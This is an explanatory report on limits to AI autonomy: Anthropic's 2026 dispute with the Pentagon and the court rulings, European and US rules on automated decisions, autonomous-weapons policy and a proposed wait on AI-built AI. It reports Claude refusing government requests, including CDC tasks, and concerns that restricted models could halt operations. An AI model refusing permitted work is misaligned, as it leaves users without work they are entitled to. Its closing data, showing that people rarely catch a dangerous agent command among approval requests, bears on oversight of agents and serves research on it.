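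Anthropic did not present its ban on autonomous weapons as permanent. Amodei left room for such weapons in the future in his February statement, and both there and in private emails to the Pentagon he justified the ban by saying that the task was beyond Claude's current ability. The usage policy described prohibited uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". When Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering Americans, it replied that AI was not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters.

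Anthropic defended its surveillance limit partly on different grounds from its weapons limit. It worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, a problem that better models could fix. But it also opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a more accurate model would not resolve that objection.

Some of Anthropic's statements suggested a more lasting commitment. In a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI in democracies, and the company told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". These statements are compatible with a temporary ban if the value Anthropic meant is refusing to sell unsafe products. But someone who heard only about red lines could easily have thought that the ban on autonomous weapons was permanent.

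Anthropic may also have been informally open to exceptions to the limit. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders offered, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called them in real time. He had earlier described the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

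If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the offer made the limit more flexible but Anthropic's role harder for the Pentagon to accept, because a commander under attack would have had to call the company for permission. Exceptions written into the contract beforehand would have made the call unnecessary, but the two sides would have had to foresee the emergencies and agree on them.

### Two laws and two courts

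Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress gave the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged everything else in California.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
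| Other measures under review | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban for military contractors | None |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody in the government had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it and later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

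The memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority feared that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, even without remote control by Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

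Lin's ruling gives a milder account of two incidents that the government relied on. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a military software supplier questioned Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

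The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It concluded that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The law refers to people who may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic put its restrictions in a contract, whereas a saboteur normally hides what he has done. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing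 En Banc* (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. An American supplier with a security clearance fits "any person" more easily than "adversary". But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording does not explain.

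On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

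Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors did for it, but Trump's ban across all agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott stayed blocked.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million agreement. The company estimated that if all the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars".

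The designation also worried customers with no direct part in the dispute, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

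Anthropic has an interest in making the damage look large, and its estimate assumed that no court would intervene. Lin blocked many of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. Reuters reported in September that the company said the designation had already cost it billions, but outsiders can't easily check that figure.

The company could afford a loss of this size. Fortune reported in November 2026, based on Anthropic's securities filing, that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. The growth rates in the same report imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months. If "multiple billions" is taken at the low end as $3 billion, the loss would equal about 9% of that nine-month revenue. The $200 million agreement was worth slightly more than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

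The loss would have looked more serious in February, because Anthropic was much smaller then. The same growth rates imply first-quarter revenue of less than $5 billion. Anthropic's leaders could not have known that sales would more than triple by the summer.

How much of this resulted from the limit itself depends on which court was right about the government's motive. If Lin was right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public, and a company that refused quietly might have lost only its contract. If the D.C. Circuit's majority was right, refusing an essential term was enough to exclude a supplier from all Pentagon work. Any company that insisted on a limit would then risk losing more than its contract, however politely it refused.

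### What rivals did

Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. OpenAI kept a limit on autonomous weapons, but it applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

If the Pentagon changed its policy to let a drone choose and attack human targets without an operator, and no law forbade it, Anthropic's terms would still prohibit using Claude for this. OpenAI's limit would hold only if its contract locks in the old policy, which Howard and Versweyveld doubt.

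In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He wrote it the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about how well those safeguards work. The more basic difference between the two companies' limits is that OpenAI's follows rules the government makes, while Anthropic's would have restricted the government more than those rules did.

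Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised such concerns. He had a reason to exaggerate while bargaining, but his "any lawful use" order left suppliers little room for a limit stricter than the law, and in 2025 Google had already dropped its pledge against building weapons.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic. These employees may make it harder for their employers to abandon limits in future, but they did not control their employers' contracts.

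### Keeping a promise without preventing the act

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its intentions than a promise made when nothing was at stake. In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals learn little about a firm while the firm loses little by keeping up its reputation. Anthropic kept its limit both after the government threatened it with exclusion and after the punishment began. But giving way would also have hurt Anthropic, because Amodei had defended the limit in public, and customers and employees would have seen him abandon it under threat.

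Anthropic set the limit because it believed Claude was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and it still believed this during the dispute. The dispute therefore did not test whether the company would keep the limit permanently. If Claude became reliable enough, Anthropic could allow its use in these weapons without breaking its word. A harder test would be one in which the Pentagon wanted the limit removed, rivals had a good safety record with similar weapons, and Anthropic's own evidence was mixed.

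Few suppliers are in as strong a position as Anthropic was. Most of its revenue came from outside the Pentagon, and parts of the government still wanted its technology. In April, while the Pentagon was excluding the company, journalists reported that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. A firm that sold only to the military, or whose product was easy to replace, would have found the same threat much harder to resist.

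Anthropic's promise also covered only Claude. The Pentagon could still buy another company's model for the same purpose, and both Hegseth and Lin said so. The refusal may have delayed the use of AI in autonomous weapons if Claude was better suited to the task than its competitors, but there is no public evidence of a delay.

Even while the contract was in force, Anthropic had no direct way to detect or prevent a breach. A restriction trained into the model would have been harder for the Pentagon to evade. But the D.C. Circuit's majority counted built-in restrictions as part of the security risk. If that reasoning stands, a supplier that makes its limit harder for the military to evade also strengthens the military's legal case for excluding that supplier.

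The punishment may influence other companies. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. Another supplier can now expect that if it insists on such a limit, it might lose far more than one contract, and a competitor may take the work the same day. Some of the bills now before Congress would bind the Pentagon itself, which would remove that competition because the limit would apply whichever company supplied the model.

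## Legislative and treaty records on automated decisions

For decades, European laws have limited automated decisions for every competitor at once. France's data protection act of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behavior by an automated profile, and barred officials and companies from using one as the only basis for a decision. In 1995, the European Union told its members to adopt a similar rule. It later included one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly in every member country since May 2018.

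### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing an online loan application is one of the regulation's own examples. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- An EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides safeguards.
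- The person has explicitly consented.

An organization that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Software may use health data and other sensitive information for such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an insurer in Paris could not let software refuse medical claims just because its contracts made this necessary. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For an insurer with annual revenue of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million. That equals eight years of savings if replacing its doctors with software saves €10 million a year. The actual fine could be much lower, and a regulator would first have to discover the breach.

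Companies could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee accept whatever the software proposes. European regulators wrote in 2018 that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the dismissals was much more than symbolic.

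The EU's Court of Justice went further that December, ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused them a loan, one person asked SCHUFA to explain their score, but it gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. Without the ruling, people in this position could be left with no explanation, because a bank can say that one of its employees decided, and it usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

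The SCHUFA judgment makes nominal compliance riskier, because a human signature is no longer enough to show that a person made the decision. A court might apply the same reasoning to a company whose software recommends refusals that an insurer's doctors almost always accept. It remains unclear how much reliance is too much. The court did not have to set a precise threshold, because in the German case a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

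### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect in February 2026 and let organizations make most significant decisions by software alone. The organization must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general ban still applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British insurer may therefore refuse a claim for a stolen car automatically, but usually not a claim for surgery.

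For ordinary data, Parliament repealed a limit on autonomy and replaced it with a right of appeal. Suppose software refuses 100,000 loan applications and 2% of the applicants ask for a human review. People would review 2,000 refusals, and the other 98,000 would stand without a human decision.

The act tightens the old wording by treating a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement". Approval by an employee who reads none of the cases does not count. However, Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of cases have meaningful human involvement. A future minister could therefore redefine the limit without a new act, for example by declaring that approving a batch of 500 decisions at once is meaningful.

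The British government argued that Article 22 was confusing and discouraged useful automation, and it expected the act as a whole to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, objected that people would now have to discover and challenge bad decisions themselves. Both arguments have some force, since a quick automated answer suits many loan applicants, but the act does not require lenders to show that their software decides as well as a person would.

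The EU had some power over how much Britain could loosen its data protection rules, because it can restrict transfers of personal data to countries with much weaker protection. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its approval of British law until 2031, so it evidently did not think the new rules weakened protection too much.

### The EU's own revisions

The Commission had by then proposed to loosen Article 22. In November 2025 it published two "omnibus" proposals, one on data and one on AI, that would each amend several existing rules. The data proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

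For example, a bank with 50 loan officers would currently struggle to argue that automated refusals are "necessary", because its officers could decide the applications. Under the proposal, the law would still use the word "necessary", but it would exclude much less because having those officers would no longer count against the bank.

The Commission wanted to give companies more legal certainty and lower their costs. It said the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The technologist Robin Berjon agreed that Europe's rules had become more complicated than they were worth, but concluded in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that most of the data provisions would work against the Commission's aims.

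Workers may lose more than the change to Article 22 suggests. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment first. Uber drivers had defended their rights at work by using the GDPR to see their own data. If such requests become harder to make, fewer people will learn that software dismissed them, and a ban on automated dismissals will protect them less.

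The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, described negotiations with the European Parliament as the next step. The proposal was still pending in mid-November, so at the start of December 2026 Article 22 of the GDPR still has its original text and the broader scope that the SCHUFA judgment gave it.

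The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or price health insurance. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and must account for automation bias. Organizations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. But the act rarely requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt.

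These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. At the end of June the Council gave final approval to a revision, EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The revision postponed the duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Technical standards were late, and companies had reason to complain that they could not tell how to comply. The revision also tightened some rules by banning AI uses such as making intimate deepfakes without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

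The delay is an example of time inconsistency, although it may have been sensible. In 2024, legislators found it easy to impose costs that would begin two years later, but they postponed the start date about five weeks before the costs were due to begin. Postponement can weaken a limit without changing its requirements, and nothing prevents legislators from postponing this one again.

### Doctors, insurers and prescriptions

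California has one of the strictest civilian limits on AI autonomy. Since January 2025, SB 1120 has allowed only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may still use AI to approve treatment, so the law slows only the decisions most likely to hurt patients, and insurers can save money by automating the rest.

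Requiring a doctor to make the decision does not guarantee much thought. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and applied only after patients had received care. California's law is meant to prevent such reviews by requiring the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further, requiring the insurer's medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Regulators would still need to examine files or working times to find out whether reviewers meet these requirements.

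California's law also has limited reach because most Americans with employer insurance belong to plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules. Congress could narrow that reach further. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expected that supporters of overriding state AI laws might try again in the 2027 defense bill, after Congress dropped a similar provision the year before.

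Utah, by contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's decision. The trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can act alone.

Utah officials argued that slow prescription renewals cause patients to miss doses and can land them in hospital. The American Medical Association warned that leaving physicians out poses serious risks. Doctronic had reported that its software matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an existing drug no longer suits a patient.

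Testing the software on renewals before releasing it is a good way to decide whether a limit is still needed, but 250 cases are too few to detect rare harm. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or about 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals.

One state could adopt both Utah's trial and California's law, because the trial lets software give patients what they have already been prescribed and the law bars software from taking treatment away.

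### Why the Pentagon's directive is not a ban

American law does not protect people facing autonomous weapons the way California law protects patients. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

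A commander can meet this standard without approving individual targets, by using judgment about where, when and why to use a weapon. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy vehicles are there, and launch a drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself for the next hour. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

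Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch objected partly for that reason, and considered the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. Supporters of a flexible standard can reply that defending a ship from missiles and hunting people in a city call for different amounts of human control. That is a good argument against one rule for all weapons, but it does not explain why the directive sets no minimum level of human control for attacks on people.

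The directive does require a review by senior officials. Congress has gradually required more reporting on this process, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The Pentagon must now report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, and must give its reasons within 30 days whenever it waives the review. But it does not have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than predicted.

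In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The same memorandum requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year to keep up with AI's abilities. Annual review can correct outdated rules, but it also gives officials a regular chance to loosen them. Hegseth had written in January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

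### The 2027 defense bill

Congress could take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the draft to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who was responsible for some of the draft's provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", according to NOTUS.

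The draft would turn the directive's review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its policy. It would also require the Pentagon to build weapons that operators can supervise, stop and control manually, and to keep records of how the weapons select targets. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also describes a new database of failures and near misses. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could leave it too weak to do the work.

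Like the directive, the draft does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. It largely endorses them and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Much of it follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the language.

The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. The definitions classify weapons by their danger without specifying what a human must do. An armed drone would be at level 2 whether a person approved each target or only pressed the launch button.

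The draft's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from another bill, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate. The bill defines the phrase partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or end a system's use of force. But the definition provides for human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". A designer who built a weapon that nobody could call back might argue that its design made intervention inappropriate.

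The Coons-Reed bill would let the defense secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors from the bill's review rules, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify Congress's defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This is close to a procedure for justified revision, because it requires evidence and lets someone outside the Pentagon refuse. Its weakness is that the secretary judges the evidence and the exemption stands unless a committee objects.

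The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach. Its text would direct the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and preserve "existing human command responsibility", including ways to identify who authorized, supervised and could end an attack. Identifying the commander would make it easier to assign blame afterward, but the commander would not have to approve each target.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that detailed rules like the Senate's will become obsolete. They suggest that if Congress chooses such rules, it could have them expire after one or two years so that legislators must reconsider them. Even a strict law would then be temporary, and opponents could end it by blocking its renewal.

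None of this text is law yet. The House passed its bill in July, but on 14 July a Senate motion to open debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. On 3 December, Congress was considering whether to add stricter chip export controls, according to The Washington Sun.

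The Pentagon began reorganizing without waiting for the bill. The Senate committee had recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and Vincent reported that by December an internal memo was setting deadlines for it.

### Nuclear launch

The Senate draft is much firmer about nuclear weapons. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", without the qualifier "appropriate". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. In the defense act for 2025, Congress had only declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires human action.

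The ban would not cover the work that leads up to a launch decision. Gillibrand proposed a separate bill to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include it. Suppose AI detects an attack and recommends which cities or bases to strike, and the president has six minutes to respond. The president would still decide, as the ban requires, but might have no way to check the warning or think of an alternative.

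On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections. Neither country was known to want software that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, so the statement is weak evidence of what either would do if automatic launch became useful.

A better reason for optimism is that the Soviet Union turned down a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation, even under great pressure. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could respond. They considered automating retaliation completely, but built a system that left the final step to officers in a bunker. Leaders have a strong interest in not giving a machine this power. States with missile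 submarines also have less need for speed, because those submarines could still retaliate after a first strike.

### The Geneva talks

For other weapons, most states want an international rule, but they have been negotiating in a forum where any one of them can block it. That forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, produced the ban on blinding lasers. It has 128 members and decides by consensus. In the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution on further talks about autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

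At a week-long conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU. The other delegations held informal talks instead. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

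Supporters of rules also disagreed among themselves. France wanted a document with both binding and nonbinding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" and avoided calling it binding. In the last hours, countries including Brazil, Ireland and Austria softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and government experts are due to report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The critics seem closer to right about the legal result, since no country has to change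 its conduct before 2028.

States that oppose a binding treaty often argue that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, which, like any other weapon, must be used in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The United States has also argued that better targeting could save civilians. Both arguments deserve to be taken seriously, but they also suit the interests of the states making them, because a military with a large lead in AI would lose more from a ban than one without.

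Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in 1997. Such a treaty could be strict because Russia and the United States would have no veto. But the two countries would probably not join, so the states most able to build these weapons would remain free to use them.

Armies are beginning to rely on autonomy. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets with no operator, even when jamming cuts its radio link. Ukraine's strikes on Russian airfields in June 2025 involved less autonomy. Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets, and onboard AI let the drones continue if they lost the signal.

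It is uncertain whether any weapon has killed people fully autonomously. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have done so in Libya, but the drone's manufacturer disputes this. Investigators can tell from a drone's wreckage what its software was able to do, but they may not be able to tell whether a person approved its last attack.

Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to use drones that can choose targets without an operator, since a drone that needs human approval becomes useless when its signal fails. By 2028 more armies may depend on these drones, and regulators' experience with one-person train crews suggests that a practice is harder to ban once people depend on it.

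### AI that builds AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about a different kind of limit, on how fast AI may take over the work of improving itself. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not propose a particular limit.

Amodei made a more specific proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After building a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting that model help build the next one. The wait would give people time to find a dangerous flaw before the model could pass it on to its successor. Amodei also proposed outside tests, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

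The plan would delay full automation of AI research without forbidding it, since a lab could hand the work to its model on day 91. The delay would also slow labs more as AI improved. If a lab needs 180 days to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 270 days and cuts the pace by a third. If AI later shortens the building time to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 120 days and cuts the pace by three-quarters. These figures assume that no useful work happens during the wait. As the rule slowed labs more, they would have more to gain from repealing it.

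A lab could also try to avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". Legislators could add the improvements together, but they would need a measure of strength that the labs could not easily manipulate.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. Some of the plan could have that effect, because a rich company can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a new one can, and Anthropic would help write rules it already knows how to follow. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because waiting would set the leading lab back the most and give others time to catch up.

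Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would probably want a law that binds them all, but established companies would probably also support rules that keep out newcomers. Either motive could explain their support, so it doesn't settle the argument. The details of a bill would be better evidence. So far the proposal has no legal force.

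### Which limits moved, and in which direction

| Limit | Legal force in December 2026 | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 22 | Binding, with exceptions | Tightened by the SCHUFA judgment; loosening proposed |
| British rules on automated decisions | Binding | Mostly loosened |
| AI Act's human oversight duties | Law, but most do not yet apply | Postponed |
| California's rule on insurance denials | Binding on plans under state law | Tightened |
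| Utah's prescription renewals | One-company trial | Loosened for the trial |
| Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite | Under revision, with more reporting to Congress |
| Senate draft's ban on AI nuclear launch | None unless Congress enacts it | Tightening proposed |
| US-China statement on nuclear control | None | New in 2024 |
| International rules on autonomous weapons | No specific treaty | Talks extended to 2028 |
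| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | None | Proposed |

Binding law on automated decisions is strongest for loans and medical treatment and weakest for military decisions that could start a war, partly because of foreign competition. An insurer has to follow California's law if it wants customers there, whereas a military that accepts a limit cannot make its enemies accept one too. Europe loosened or delayed its rules largely out of concern for competitiveness, although affected companies also had legitimate complaints about unclear law.

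Civilian limits also have the advantage that the people they protect can help enforce them. Uber's drivers and the loan applicant in the SCHUFA case knew that a decision had gone against them and could take a company to court. An autonomous drone may kill the person it attacks by mistake, and any survivors may never learn whether anyone approved the strike.

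## Experiments and usage data on human approval

Someone who signs an approval could have stopped the action but may not have considered doing so. Researchers can test for this nominal compliance by mixing wrong proposals in with right ones and counting how many people accept the wrong ones.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. The experiment tested 80 students, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better. Those with it missed problems it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when their instruments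 contradicted it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A doctor with a long queue of claims to approve works under much the same conditions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital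 would probably not keep using a real product that was wrong this often. The results therefore show how strongly advice can sway an expert, but not how often it does so in practice.

A newer experiment found that experience protected readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without its help, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the difference between the two studies may be partly due to chance.

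### Approving an agent's commands

AI agents ask for approval much more often than a mammography system does. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after answering 50 or more requests.

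An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the automated check would have stopped another 0.6% of all the commands.

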